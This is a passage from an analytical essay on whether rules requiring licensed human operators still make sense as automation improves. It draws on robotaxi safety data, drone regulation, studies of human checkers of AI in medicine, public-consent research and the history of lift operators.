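The choice of human drivers for the comparison matters more. Waymo compares its cars with everyone on the road, including people who are drunk or texting. To decide whether a taxi needs a licensed driver, a regulator would want a comparison with sober professionals, but Waymo says no public data exist for taxi and ride-hailing drivers. With an 82 per cent reduction, Waymo's cars could still be safer than professionals who are much better than the average driver, but nobody has measured how much better professionals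 are.

Deaths are also too rare to judge on their own. About 1.2 people die per 100 million miles driven in the United States, so average drivers might have caused about three deaths over Waymo's distance. Even a record with no deaths would have been barely distinguishable from luck.

All of these comparisons cover only surface streets. Waymo began offering freeway rides to the public in November 2025 and paused them the following May, after its cars drove into construction zones. It resumed in late July with new software. In November three of its cars entered a construction closure on Highway 101, and another appeared to try to get past highway patrol cars holding back traffic, according to KQED's *‘Hazard to Public Safety’*.

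On 11 November 2026, California's DMV barred Waymo's driverless cars from every freeway in the state, calling them an "imminent hazard to public safety". Incidents involving the cars in construction zones had caused no collisions or injuries. Before the cars can return, Waymo must show that they can detect and respond safely to construction zones and emergency vehicles, according to *DMV Grounds Waymo Robotaxis on California Freeways, Including LA* (2026). Paoletto (2026) reported in *California bans Waymo on freeways amid "imminent hazard" warning* that Waymo plans to keep testing on highways in the meantime with a trained specialist in the car.

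The ban is consistent with Waymo's good record on city streets, because a low crash rate in one setting is weak evidence about another. The American railroad regulator refused to accept small railroads' experience as proof for large ones for the same reason. California could act before anyone was hurt because it knew about the near misses and could restrict one kind of driving without closing the whole service.

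Losing a permit can also be a harsher penalty than a fine. In October 2023 a human driver in San Francisco hit a pedestrian and threw her into the path of a robotaxi run by Cruise, a subsidiary of General Motors. The robotaxi hit her and stopped, then dragged her about 20 feet while trying to pull over. California suspended Cruise's driverless permits three weeks later, saying among other things that the company had misrepresented the safety of its technology. General Motors stopped funding the robotaxi business in December 2024. The suspension penalised the company rather than a licensed driver, and the threat of such a penalty gives managers a strong reason to care about safety.

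Pulling over is normally the safe choice, but a driver who had just hit someone would probably have got out to look first. Stopping can also cause trouble when many cars do it at once. During a power cut in San Francisco in December 2025, Waymo's cars stopped at intersections where the traffic lights had failed. Many were waiting for remote staff to confirm what to do, and requests came in faster than staff could answer them.

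### Drones and the certificate that would disappear

Under current US rules, a person who flies a small drone commercially needs a remote pilot certificate from the FAA and normally has to keep the drone in sight. A company that wants to deliver parcels over longer distances needs special permission. In August 2025 the FAA proposed new rules, Part 108, to make such flights routine for drones weighing up to 1,320 pounds, generally below 400 feet.

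Part 108 would move responsibility from the pilot to the company. The company would hold either a permit, for less risky operations, or a certificate, for larger ones that need closer oversight. It would appoint an operations supervisor, who would be responsible for safety, and flight coordinators, who would watch the drones and intervene if necessary. All of them would have to pass a federal security check, but none would need a pilot's certificate. The company would train them and decide whether they were competent.

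The FAA reasons that the drones would largely fly themselves, so traditional piloting skills would matter less than the company's procedures. The nuclear regulator reasoned similarly about reactors whose safety analysis doesn't rely on human action, but it had to keep a form of licence for their operators.

A drone has no pilot looking out of a window, so it needs another way to avoid aircraft. The proposal would often give it the right of way over crewed aircraft that do not broadcast their position electronically. The exceptions would be aircraft near airports and heliports, in busy controlled airspace and over the most crowded areas. Elsewhere, the pilot of an old aeroplane without a transmitter would have to give way to a small drone that might be almost impossible to see. The FAA reopened public comments on this point in January 2026. A later report by the Government Accountability Office,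 which audits federal agencies for Congress, found gaps in the FAA's planning for collision avoidance.

The Part 108 rule was still unfinished on 3 December 2026, four days before its legal deadline of 7 December (Ryan, 2026, *FAA Approaches December Deadline for Part 108 Rule*). The White House office that reviews regulations received the final version on 10 July. The published version may differ from the proposal.

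### Four features that make it easier to let the human go

The cases differ in whether the machine works in a closed environment, whether it can stop safely, how bad the worst accident could be, and how much operating data exists. The last two rows below describe jobs for which US rules still generally require two people.

| Operation | Closed environment | Safe state to stop in | Worst plausible accident | Operating data |
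|---|---|---|---|---|
| Unattended metro | Yes | Yes, in most emergencies | Hundreds of casualties | Decades, on many lines |
| AutoHaul | Mostly | Yes, if the brakes hold | A few deaths at a crossing or work site | Millions of kilometres |
| Robotaxi | No | Usually, though a stopped car can be a hazard | A few deaths per crash | Over 271 million miles, mostly on city streets |
| Delivery drone | No, though it flies low | Partly, if it has somewhere to land | Collision with a crewed aircraft | Growing, mostly from small drones |
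| Airliner with one pilot | No | No, it has to reach a runway | Hundreds of deaths | Almost none for large jets |
| US main-line freight train with one person | Partly | Yes, if the brakes hold | Dozens of deaths, with dangerous cargo | Very little |

No single feature explains the pattern. A metro accident could injure hundreds of people, but the track is sealed and trains have an easy way to stop. Robotaxis work on open streets and lack an equally easy way to stop, but each crash endangers few people and their operators can collect a great deal of data.

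Those two advantages are connected. If a single failure can do only limited harm, a regulator can allow a trial and learn from the results. A trial also needs less data when accidents are common. By the same rule of three used for failure-free flights, a car needs about 800,000 miles without an injury crash to show, with 95 per cent confidence, that it has fewer of them per mile than human drivers in Waymo's cities. The same test for deaths takes about 250 million miles without one. An airliner that has to meet a limit of one catastrophe per billion hours would need three billion hours without one, which is more than thirty years of flying by all the world's airlines.

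The features do not explain everything. An American railroad running one-person trains with harmless cargo on a quiet route would look quite similar to AutoHaul, yet it would still need special approval. Differences in law, land ownership and union strength probably matter too. With only six examples, it would be easy to find another set of features that fits equally well.

The table also covers only one accident at a time, which makes fleets look safer than they are. As with prescribing software, one bad update could affect every car at once, so California's power to limit fleet size is useful. A company could install an update in a few cars first and drive them enough miles to reveal a common fault, but a rare fault could still reach the whole fleet.

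## Do human checkers catch the machine's errors?

Many licensed-human rules rest on the hope that a person who checks each of a machine's decisions might stop a rare software fault before it reaches a whole fleet. This depends on the checker either catching the machine's errors or having tacit knowledge that the machine lacks. Psychologists have doubted since the 1980s that people can check a machine well when it handles most of the work. Researchers have since run many experiments to test this, including several with doctors.

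### What automation leaves for the operator

The psychologist Lisanne Bainbridge described this problem in industrial plants and aircraft in *Ironies of Automation* (1983). Designers automate the tasks they know how to automate, leaving the operator to do the rest and monitor the machine. Monitoring provides no practice, so even experienced operators gradually lose their manual skills and their ability to recall how the plant behaves. Yet they mostly have to take over when something has gone wrong, which takes more skill than usual.

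An operator who takes over suddenly also knows little about what the plant is doing. Bainbridge noted that people who ran plants by hand might arrive 15 to 30 minutes before their shift to get a feel for the process, but an operator who takes over in an emergency doesn't have that time.

Experiments published in 1950 showed that even highly motivated people cannot keep an effective watch for more than about half an hour on a display where very little happens. An alarm can replace the watching, but then somebody has to notice when the alarm fails. Making operators keep a log does not solve this, because people can write down numbers without noticing what they are. Bainbridge called it "an impossible task" to check a computer that was installed because it makes better decisions than people, since the operator has no good way to judge those decisions.

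Bainbridge recommended simulator practice or a short period of manual control in each shift, and automatic shutdown wherever shutting down is simple and cheap. She did not conclude that plants should remove their operators. The most reliable systems may need the most spending on training, because their operators get the least practice with real faults. This is a good argument for the licensing rules that make reactor operators rehearse accidents. But no simulator can reproduce a fault that nobody has thought of, so she wanted training to teach general strategies as well as set responses.

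### Do skills really fade?

Bainbridge's paper contains few measurements, but colonoscopy offers a fairly direct test, because researchers can count how often doctors find adenomas, growths that may turn into bowel cancer. In late 2021 four Polish centres introduced software that marks possible growths on the screen, and used it on some days but not others. In *Endoscopist deskilling risk after exposure to artificial intelligence in colonoscopy*, Budzyń, Romańczyk and colleagues (2025) compared examinations done without AI in the three months before the software was introduced and the three months after. The 19 doctors, who had each done more than 2,000 colonoscopies, found at least one adenoma in 28.4 per cent of 795 patients before and 22.4 per cent of 648 patients afterwards.

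Lost skill is only one possible explanation. Poland suspended its screening programme in January 2022, so the centres took more patients from their waiting lists and did almost twice as many colonoscopies in the second period. Zhou (2025), in *Artificial Intelligence in Colonoscopy*, objected that the patients differed between the periods and that the study did not report how long doctors spent looking. Even with the AI switched on, doctors found adenomas in only 25.3 per cent of patients, so either the loss of skill outweighed the software's help or something else had changed.

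Two other studies found no lasting loss of skill. *Learning and deskilling effects of artificial intelligence in colonoscopy among endoscopists* (Pedersen, Mori and colleagues, 2026) followed 13 doctors in Norway through 5,013 colonoscopies before, during and after a period with AI. The less experienced doctors found polyps of at least five millimetres in 31.9 per cent of patients before AI, 39.5 per cent with it and 36.3 per cent after researchers took it away. The experienced doctors' rate barely changed. In a Japanese hospital that put AI in half of its examination rooms, *Long-term impact of computer-aided adenoma detection* (2025) found no decline over time in detection in the other rooms. Both studies ran for years, so growing experience could have hidden some loss.

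Pedersen and colleagues suggest that the results may differ because the Polish doctors were still using AI on other days and had got into the habit of waiting for its marks, whereas the Norwegian doctors had stopped using it. If so, the effect is temporary, but it would still matter for a licensed operator, who has to take over from a machine at short notice.

Doctors may still have good reason to use the software. In a study of more than 334,000 colonoscopies at US veterans' hospitals, AI raised adenoma detection at every skill level (Calafiore, 2026, *AI lifts adenoma detection across all skill levels*). Some loss of unaided skill may be worth accepting if the machine rarely fails, but it makes the person a weaker backup than the rule assumes.

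### Knowledge that nobody wrote down

A human might also be worth keeping for knowledge they can't put into words. The philosopher Michael Polanyi wrote in *The Tacit Dimension* (1966) that "we can know more than we can tell". People recognise a face among thousands without being able to say how. Polanyi had earlier worked out the rule a cyclist follows to stay upright: for a given angle of lean, the sharpness of the turn varies inversely with the square of the speed. Few cyclists know this rule, and learning it would not teach anyone to ride.

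In the early 1970s the sociologist Harry Collins studied laboratories that were trying to copy a new kind of laser. None of them succeeded from published papers alone. Every team that built a working laser had been in contact with people who already had one. Collins later divided tacit knowledge by the reason it stays unspoken:

- *Relational* knowledge could go into a manual, but experts keep it secret or don't realise that others lack it.
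- *Somatic* knowledge depends on the body, like balancing on a bicycle.
- *Collective* knowledge comes from living among other people, like knowing how drivers in a particular city give way to each other.

Collins thought engineers could in principle build machines with relational and somatic knowledge, but that nobody knew how to give a machine collective knowledge.

Tacit knowledge saved many lives on 19 July 1989, when the tail engine of a United Airlines DC-10 broke apart over Iowa. The debris disabled all three hydraulic systems, leaving the pilots without working flight controls. The manufacturer had thought this so unlikely that the pilots had no procedure for it. Captain Al Haynes and his crew found that they could steer roughly by changing the thrust of the two remaining engines. Dennis Fitch, an off-duty instructor travelling as a passenger, worked the throttles. They reached the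 airport at Sioux City about 45 minutes after the failure, but the aircraft broke up on landing. Of the 296 people on board, 184 survived. After simulator trials, investigators concluded that a safe landing had been practically impossible and that the crew had done far better than anyone could expect.

Improvisation does not always work. Four years earlier, the crew of a Japan Airlines 747 also lost their hydraulics and tried to steer with the engines. They stayed in the air for about half an hour, but 520 of the 524 people on board died. At Three Mile Island, the crew overrode the automatic response and made the accident much worse. Still, there is evidence for tacit knowledge beyond rescues. *The ironies of human factors* (2025) calls human variability an "indispensable asset" and argues that few of the usual safety measures, such as procedures and training, would work without it.

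Current AI weakens the argument considerably. Polanyi's point matters most when a programmer has to write rules for the machine, but a system that learns from examples doesn't need them. Software now recognises faces and diagnoses eye disease from photographs. Waymo's cars coordinate with human drivers in city traffic, which is close to Collins's own example of collective knowledge. Engineers can also automate an improvisation once somebody has thought of it. After Sioux City, NASA developed software that controls an aircraft using only its engines, and in 1995 a test pilot used it to land an MD-11 airliner.

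The argument still holds where the machine has too few examples to learn from, or where the person has information the machine doesn't receive, like the freight engineers who recognise a stretch of track by its smell. Waymo's trouble with freeway construction zones shows that such gaps still exist. But a regulator can no longer assume that a machine lacks know-how merely because nobody can write it down. The regulator would have to test the machine and the human on unfamiliar failures and compare the results.

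### How a good checker can add errors

Checkers also introduce errors when they override correct decisions. Suppose a machine makes 100,000 decisions and gets one in 1,000 wrong, for a total of 100 errors. A checker who catches 60 per cent of those errors but wrongly overrides 0.1 per cent of the correct decisions removes 60 errors and adds about 100.

- The machine makes 100 errors.
- The checker catches 60 of them, so 40 remain.
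- The checker wrongly overrides 0.1 per cent of the 99,900 correct decisions, which adds about 100 errors.
- The total is about 140.

This checker wrongly overrides only one in every 1,000 correct decisions, but still increases the number of errors by 40 per cent. The machine is right so often that even this low rate produces many errors.

More generally, let *p* be the machine's error rate, *c* the share of its errors that the checker catches, and *w* the share of correct decisions that the checker wrongly overrides. For each decision, checking removes *pc* errors on average and adds (1 − *p*)*w*. It therefore reduces errors only if

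*w* < *pc* / (1 − *p*)

In the example, the break-even rate is 0.06 per cent, or one wrong override for every 1,665 correct decisions. It falls as the machine improves:

| Machine's error rate | Break-even override rate if the checker catches 60% | If the checker catches 30% |
|---|---|---|
| 1 in 100 | 0.61% | 0.30% |
| 1 in 1,000 | 0.060% | 0.030% |
| 1 in 10,000 | 0.0060% | 0.0030% |
| 1 in 100,000 | 0.00060% | 0.00030% |

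A more accurate machine probably also lowers the share of errors that checkers catch. Someone who checks 200 decisions a day will see an error about once a week if the machine errs once in 1,000 decisions, but only once in ten weeks if it errs once in 10,000. Bainbridge's point about attention suggests that the checker will be less ready for an error when errors are rarer.

The same calculation applies to real doctors. In *Large language models improve physician accuracy but lead to false reliance*, Chanda, Wies and colleagues (2026) gave 46 doctors 16 multiple-choice dermatology questions each. The doctors answered alone, then saw an AI system's answer and its sources, and could change their own answer. Their accuracy rose from 70.8 to 82.6 per cent.

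But the AI alone would have done better. The study's counts imply that it was wrong in 92 of the 736 cases, while the doctors' final answers were wrong in 128. The doctors gave the right final answer in 31 of the 92 cases that the AI got wrong (34 per cent), and a wrong one in 67 of the 644 that it got right (10.4 per cent). To match the AI, they would have had to keep that second figure down to 4.8 per cent. The cases were exam questions, so the doctors could not examine a patient or order a test, and a human checker might have had an advantage there.

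### Do people and AI do better together?

Other experiments show a similar pattern. *When Are Combinations of Humans and AI Useful?* (Vaccaro, Almaatouq and Malone, 2024) pooled 370 results from 106 experiments. On average, people working with AI did better than people alone, but 0.23 standard deviations worse than the better of the two working alone. The combination beat the human alone by 0.46 standard deviations when the human was better than the AI, but did 0.54 standard deviations worse than the AI alone when the AI was better.

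Vaccaro and colleagues cite an experiment that tested people with and without an AI's advice. At spotting fake hotel reviews, the AI alone was right 73 per cent of the time, people alone 55 per cent, and people with the AI's advice 69 per cent. At identifying birds, the AI again scored 73 per cent, but people scored 81 per cent alone and 90 per cent with advice. Vaccaro and colleagues suggest that people who are good at a task also know when to trust the machine.

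The shortfall also appears in newer research. Vaccaro, Almaatouq and Malone (2026), in *AutoAnalysis*, used AI agents to find and analyse 420 papers on generative AI. People with AI beat people alone by 0.53 standard deviations, but in the 171 comparisons that also tested the AI alone, they trailed whichever did better alone, the person or the AI, by 0.35. The results were better when people and AI handled different parts of a task, although this could reflect other differences between the experiments. *Confirmation bias* (2025) had pointed out that the shortfall disappeared in the 2024 analysis when it covered only studies from 2022 and 2023.

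These averages slightly understate how well the combinations did by comparison, because choosing the better performer after seeing the results also rewards luck. They also come from very different tasks, few of which resemble waiting for a rare emergency. Yet the pattern holds for qualified professionals too. *AI Consilium* (2026) summarises three randomised trials in which doctors with AI did not clearly outperform the AI alone. So a licence holder who is worse than the machine at a task will probably not improve its decisions by having the final say.

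### Why checkers miss errors

One reason is automation bias, the tendency to accept a machine's output without checking it enough. In a 2025 trial in Pakistan, 44 doctors diagnosed six written cases and could consult advice from ChatGPT. For half of the doctors, researchers had planted errors in the advice on three cases. Those doctors scored 73.3 per cent, against 84.9 per cent for doctors whose advice had no errors, according to *Automation Bias in Large Language Model Assisted Diagnostic Reasoning Among AI-Trained Physicians*. About 70 per cent of the doctors chose to use the advice, according to NEJM Clinician's *When AI Steers Clinicians Wrong*.

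All the doctors had taken a 20-hour course that covered how to evaluate AI output critically, so such training does not reliably prevent the problem. However, part of the gap between the groups may exist because one group had good advice on three more cases, not because bad advice misled the other. A third group without AI would have shown how much each effect contributed to the gap.

Experienced checkers catch more of the machine's errors than inexperienced ones, but they still miss many. *Augmentation or erosion?*, a review of AI in clinical reasoning, reports an experiment in which 27 radiologists read mammograms with advice that was sometimes deliberately wrong. When the advice was wrong, inexperienced radiologists' accuracy fell from about 80 to 20 per cent, and very experienced radiologists' accuracy fell from 82 to 46 per cent.

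Some checkers do much better. In a trial of software for lung pathology, the AI was wrong in 120 of 5,264 readings, but adopting its error made the pathologist less accurate in only 12 of them, according to *A Clinically Validated Foundation Model for Comprehensive Lung Pathology Interpretation* (2026). Pathologists can compare the software's answer with the tissue itself, which may explain the difference.

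### The Swedish mammography trial

The best evidence about removing a human checker comes from MASAI, a Swedish trial of breast cancer screening. Two radiologists normally read each mammogram. In the trial's AI group, software sent most scans to one radiologist and the riskiest to two. It also marked suspicious areas for the radiologists. Researchers randomly assigned 53,043 women to this system and 52,872 to normal screening, according to The ASCO Post's *Interval Cancer Rate With AI-Supported Mammography Screening*.

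The main measure was interval cancers, which doctors diagnose after a clear screening result and before the next screening, or within two years. Gommers, Hernstrom and Josefsson (2026), in *Interval cancer, sensitivity, and specificity comparing AI-supported mammography screening*, report 1.55 per 1,000 women with AI and 1.76 without. This 12 per cent difference could easily be chance, as the true result could be anywhere from 35 per cent fewer to 18 per cent more interval cancers with AI. The AI system narrowly met the researchers' preset limit of 20 per cent more.

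Screening with AI also caught 80.5 per cent of cancers, compared with 73.8 per cent without it, and did not increase false alarms. Radiologists had 44 per cent less reading to do, according to AuntMinnie's *AI-mammography finds more interval cancers, reduces workload*. Some of the extra cancers might never have harmed the patient, so interval cancers are the better measure.

MASAI is in effect an equivalence test with more than 100,000 participants, far better evidence than regulators have for single-pilot airliners or one-person freight trains. It supports dropping the second reader for most scans. But a radiologist still read every scan, so the trial cannot show whether a radiologist is needed at all.

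### Can a useless check do harm?

Ben Green, an American scholar of government algorithms, thinks requiring a human checker can be worse than useless. In *The Flaws of Policies Requiring Human Oversight of Government Algorithms* (2022), he examined 41 such policies and argued that people mostly cannot provide the oversight these policies require. In his view, the policies therefore create a false sense of security, which makes it easier for agencies to adopt flawed systems and to blame the checker when those systems fail. Green would instead require an agency to show that an algorithm is appropriate for the decision and that the proposed oversight works, and then to submit its case for public review.

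His worry applies to safety rules. Suppose a regulator will accept 40 errors per 100,000 decisions and believes a checker catches 60 per cent of the machine's errors. It can then approve a machine that makes 100 errors per 100,000 decisions. If the checker really catches only 10 per cent, 90 errors get through, and the regulator has approved a machine it would have rejected without the checker. Something similar happened in Tempe, where Uber relied on a safety driver to make up for software that delayed hard braking.

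Defenders of human oversight can answer that checkers do more than catch individual errors. Doctors who review an AI system's prescriptions, as in the first phase of Utah's Doctronic pilot, also measure how often it is wrong. Even if they miss many errors, they may notice a pattern and get a bad system stopped sooner. This is a good reason to keep people involved while a system is new, provided that somebody records what they find and acts on it. Green could accept most of this answer, because he mainly objects to oversight that nobody has tested.

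### What a checker needs

A checker needs information that does not come from the machine. In Chanda and colleagues' experiment, the doctors' first answers were right on 73 per cent of the questions the AI got right, but only 52 per cent of those it got wrong. Questions that are hard for the machine tend to be hard for people too, so a checker's general accuracy overstates their ability to catch errors. When doctors thought that one of the AI's sources supported its wrong answer, they abandoned a correct answer in 15 of 23 cases, compared with 2 of 25 when they saw no support. People also defer more when an output is harder to verify, according to *Cognitive reshaping and resurgence of humanness*.

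One remedy is to get the human's judgment before showing them the machine's. *The Past and Future of AI Scientists* (2026) raises this option for research teams. A hospital could record both answers and send disagreements to a second doctor. In the dermatology experiment, this would have caught 48 of the AI's 92 errors for review, but the second doctor would also have received 171 questions on which the AI was right and the first doctor was wrong. To do better than the AI alone, the second doctor would have had to choose the correct answer in more than 78 per cent of these disagreements.

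The time available to checkers also matters. In an experiment reported in *Stuck on Suggestions* (2026), pathologists estimated the share of tumour cells in tissue samples. They replaced a correct judgment with the AI's wrong one in about 7 per cent of 560 assessments. Time pressure did not make this more frequent, but it seemed to make the resulting errors larger. Bainbridge thought that only an automatic response could handle failures that develop within seconds, and that nobody should build the plant if engineers could not provide a reliable one and the consequences of failure were unacceptable.

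Checkers also need practice without the machine. In a letter responding to the Polish study, Van de Sande, Sleijfer and colleagues (2025) proposed scheduling periods of work or simulation with the AI switched off, and keeping separate records of how doctors perform with and without it. Another option is to plant errors, as airports do when they add images of fake weapons to X-ray scans. This keeps people alert and measures their catch rate. Bainbridge warned that operators would stop trusting a system if its failures were artificially increased, so the checker should learn straight away which errors were planted.

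Finally, a checker needs the authority to stop a decision, which is often safer than the authority to replace it. Suppose a wrong override in the worked example only delays a correct decision for a second look, and does a tenth as much harm as a missed error. The 100 wrong overrides then do as much harm as 10 missed errors, so checking cuts the total harm from the equivalent of 100 missed errors to 50. The break-even override rate rises tenfold, to 0.6 per cent. This strengthens the case for having a pharmacist check a batch of tablets, if the pharmacist can hold it back and the employer cannot get someone else to sign instead. An airliner in flight has no equally safe way to wait, so a pilot who wrongly overrides the automation may do as much damage as the error they feared.

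## Public consent and protected jobs: the purposes that do not depend on safety

A human checker who makes a system slightly less accurate might still be worth having if the people affected want a person to decide. That argument is about legitimacy, so it still applies when machines improve. Licensed workers also still want to keep their jobs. Either motive can keep a rule in place after the safety argument for it has weakened.

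### Judgment by someone in the same position

The most ambitious argument for keeping people comes from criminal law. Brennan-Marquez and Henderson (2019), in *Artificial Intelligence and Role-Reversible Judgment*, argue that people who pass judgment in a democracy should be open to judgment themselves. A juror who convicts a neighbour could be the defendant next year. They call this role-reversibility, and they think it makes a verdict a kind of self-rule. A machine cannot stand trial, so on this view it should not convict anyone until it can, even if it would make fewer mistakes than a human juror.

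*Role-Reversible Judgments and Related Democratic Objections to AI Judges* (Ebrahimi Afrouzi, 2023) replies that role-reversibility matters because of what it achieves, and that a system of AI judges might achieve the same things by other means. *Role-Reversibility, AI, and Equitable Justice* (Henderson and Brennan-Marquez, 2023) responds that no machine could supply mercy, even in principle.

The argument supports California's rule that a health professional must make an insurer's decisions to refuse treatment better than it supports a minimum crew, because mercy has some place in those decisions but none in landing an aircraft or cooling a reactor. Pilots have something close to role-reversibility because they, unlike remote operators, would die in the same crash as their passengers. But this shared risk is useful mainly because it makes pilots careful, which is a safety argument, and it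 did not stop Andreas Lubitz from deliberately crashing a Germanwings flight in 2015.

### The case against a general right

European law already contains a limited right to a human decision. Article 22 of the General Data Protection Regulation gives people the right not to be subject to a decision "based solely on automated processing" if the decision has legal or similarly significant effects on them. The right has exceptions, for example where the person has explicitly consented.

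Huq (2020), in *A Right to a Human Decision*, looks for a principle that would justify such a right in general and finds none. He considers four:

- *Accuracy.* People might make fewer mistakes than machines, but this varies by task and often goes the other way.
- *The interests of the person affected.* People want to take part and to hear reasons. Yet an agency can hold a hearing before or after a machine decides, and human minds are opaque too.
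- *The quality of the reasoning.* A machine judges people by what has happened in similar cases, but so does an official who relies on experience.
- *Harm to others.* Automated decisions may have bad effects across society, which a person in each individual case would not necessarily prevent.

Huq also points out that people design and train the machine, so the dispute is about when humans take part. He would replace the right to a human decision with a court-enforceable right to a "well-calibrated machine decision". Adam-Prassl (2026) likewise concludes in *The Right to a Human Decision* that the right has secured neither accuracy nor dignity, and wants the law to support human agency in other ways.

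One of Huq's examples shows that pursuing legitimacy can make a public service less effective. Flint, Michigan, was digging up lead water pipes with the help of software that predicted which homes had them. In 2018, under pressure from residents, the city stopped using it. Alexis Madrigal reported in *The Atlantic* that about 70 per cent of the excavations in 2017 had found pipes to replace, compared with 15 per cent in 2018. At those rates, finding 1,000 bad pipes takes about 1,400 holes with the software and 6,700 without it. Residents understandably wanted someone to look at every pipe, because officials had told them for months that poisoned water was safe. A more accurate program would not have repaired their distrust, but dropping the software left more families waiting for new pipes.

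Huq's argument against a universal right is persuasive. It is weaker against a community's decision to have a person in a particular job, because a democracy can choose to pay for that without deriving the choice from a general principle.

### Do people find human decisions fairer?

In *Having Your Day in Robot Court* (2022), Chen, Stremitzer and Tobia asked 1,710 Americans to read about a man whose request for a refund, bail or a lighter sentence was denied. Some participants read that a person had made the decision and others that an algorithm had, and both decision-makers were described as highly accurate. Participants rated the algorithm's procedure 0.47 points less fair than the person's on a seven-point scale.

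Other features of the procedure mattered nearly as much. A hearing raised the rating by 0.30 points, and a decision that people could follow step by step raised it by 0.31. If those effects add up, an algorithm that offers both would score slightly higher than a human who offers neither. Participants' beliefs about accuracy and thoroughness explained more of the gap between human and algorithm ratings than whether they thought the man had a voice or the judge understood him. Much of the apparent preference for humans may therefore be a belief that humans make better decisions, and evidence could change that belief.

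Adding a human reviewer also closes the gap. *Mitigating the judicial human–AI fairness gap* (Chen, Hermstrüwer and colleagues, 2026) compared a human judge, an algorithm, and a human who reviewed an algorithm's recommendation, in two experiments with 7,651 participants. The reviewed decisions seemed as fair as purely human ones, even when the reviewer barely looked at the algorithm's recommendation. Among Black liberals, however, the review closed only part of the gap. The researchers warn of "human-washing", in which a nominal reviewer makes a flawed system look legitimate. A physician's name on a prescription that the physician never saw could have the same effect.

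Results outside imagined courtrooms are less consistent. *AI-Based Decision Making* (Esch, Fares and colleagues, 2026) reports a field experiment with 329 German university students who were being assigned real course topics. Lecturers used the same procedure for everyone but told some students that an AI had made the allocation and others that a person had. How fair the students thought the allocation was depended heavily on whether they liked their topic, but not on who they were told had made it. In another experiment, about dividing money, more than 60 per cent of participants chose an algorithm over a human to decide, but they rated the humans' decisions more favourably, according to Neuroscience News' *People Prefer AI in Fairness-Related Decisions*.

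The students had little at stake, and the courtroom participants had nothing. No one in these experiments rode in a vehicle or took a medicine.

### What passengers and patients say

In 2017 the bank UBS surveyed about 8,000 people in five countries. Fifty-four per cent said they were unlikely to take a flight without a pilot, and 17 per cent said they were likely to. Half said they would not buy a ticket for one even if it cost less.

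In December 2022 the Pew Research Center asked about 11,000 American adults whether they would be comfortable if their own doctor relied on AI to diagnose disease and recommend treatment. Sixty per cent said they would be uncomfortable and 39 per cent said they would be comfortable. Forty per cent thought AI would reduce the number of mistakes. The closeness of the last two figures is consistent with the idea that comfort depends on expected accuracy, but the totals do not show whether they are the same people. Sixty-five per cent wanted AI involved in one specific use, screening their own skin for cancer. Most of these people had never used a modern chatbot, so their answers may be out of date.

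Opinions about driverless cars have changed in places where people can see the cars. GrowSF, a San Francisco political group that supports the technology, found that 44 per cent of the city's voters favoured robotaxis in September 2023 and 67 per cent did in July 2025. The Cruise accident happened between the two polls. Familiarity probably changed more minds than crash statistics did, since few voters read those statistics.

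### What happened to the lift operator

The Regulatory Review's *A Right to a Better Decision* suggests that the public preference for human decisions may fade. Lifts are the best-documented case of such a preference fading.

Early lift operators brought the car level with each floor by hand and worked the doors, which was not especially safe. According to Li's *Woolworth Building Elevators*, about 85 per cent of accidents in public lifts involved the doors around the time the building opened in New York in 1913, and careless operators sometimes left the doors unlocked or set off while people were boarding. Manufacturers responded with devices that held the car still until the door had closed.

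Lifts that needed no operator existed by 1900. In Henn (2015), *Remembering When Driverless Elevators Drew Skepticism*, the historian Lee Gray describes passengers who walked in, saw no operator and walked straight out. Such lifts then took more than fifty years to become normal.

Fear explains only part of that delay. The first push-button lifts answered one call at a time and relied on passengers to shut the doors, so they did not suit a busy office block. Engineers at the manufacturer Otis did not design a system that could collect several passengers on one trip until the mid-1920s, according to Gray's *The History of Operatorless Elevators*. Otis advertised its new controls as "safer and surer than human hands and heads". Owners also had a financial reason to buy them, because running two lifts around the clock took four operators, at about $4,000 a year. Then the Second World War largely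 halted development, according to ASME's *Safety Standards Enable Elevators to Reach New Heights*.

In September 1945 New York's lift operators went on strike and kept about 1.5 million office workers from their jobs, by Henn's account. Building owners began to demand automatic lifts, and manufacturers tried to reassure the public with advertisements that showed children pressing the buttons and a grandmother riding in the car. Each car had a red stop button and a telephone, and in 1954 Westinghouse introduced a recorded voice that told passengers what to do. Even so, many owners put operators in fully automatic lifts purely for public acceptance, and planned to keep them only until the tenants were "brave enough to do their own button pushing", as *The New Yorker* put it in a passage quoted in Elevator World's *Talking Elevators*.

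A union leader estimated that New York had 35,000 lift operators in 1950 and 10,000 in 1963 (Realtime1960s, *Elevator Man Headed for Extinction*, 1963). The Empire State Building's management was about to spend $2 million on 58 automatic lifts and dismiss 65 operators, and expected to recover the money within five years.

A safety record alone did not win public consent. Otis claimed in the 1920s that its automatic lifts were safer, but most big buildings kept their operators. Using the lifts, with a stop button within reach, seems to have changed people's minds after a strike made the old arrangement look unreliable. Passengers also lost some benefits of having an operator that were never in the job description. Nobody stopped people from crowding into the car, so the 1955 safety code had to add a design requirement to deal with overcrowding. Some women refused to board an empty lift for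 fear of who might get in next, and some buildings installed cameras.

A lift is an easy case for automation because it runs in a closed shaft and can stop safely between floors if passengers press a stop button, which an airline cannot offer.

Lift passengers could also give or refuse consent individually. Where people can do that, the legitimacy argument for a legal requirement is weak. A patient who distrusts Doctronic's software can see a doctor, and the law need not stop other patients from using it. But the residents of Lac-Mégantic could not opt out of the oil trains. When bystanders bear the risk, somebody has to decide for them, and a legislature may reasonably give weight to their fears as well as to the accident figures.

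### How licensing raises pay

People's wish for a human also benefits the workers who hold these jobs. Huq mentions a nurses' union that ran a campaign urging patients to insist on a registered nurse instead of a technological assessment. The campaign certainly served the interests of the union's members, and it may have served patients' interests too.

Milton Friedman argued in *Capitalism and Freedom* (1962) that the demand for licensing usually comes from people in the occupation rather than their customers. A licence keeps some people out, so those already in can charge more. Friedman preferred certification, even for doctors. Under certification, the state vouches for qualified people but lets customers hire anyone. Certification works badly when the customer is not the only person at risk. For example, a railway might save money by hiring an uncertified engineer, whose mistakes could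 harm people in a town along the line.

George Stigler explained in *The Theory of Economic Regulation* (1971) why occupations tend to win these contests. The benefits go to a small group that knows exactly what it stands to gain, while the costs are spread across everyone else. If the two-person train rule preserved 10,000 conductors' jobs, the $1 billion a year in wages would come to about $8 per American household, so few people besides the conductors would travel to a hearing about it.

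Morris Kleiner, an economist at the University of Minnesota, and Alan Krueger estimated in a 2013 paper that 29 per cent of American workers needed a licence, compared with under 5 per cent in the early 1950s, and that licensed workers earned about 18 per cent more than similar unlicensed workers. Some of that premium may reflect abilities that the survey did not record.

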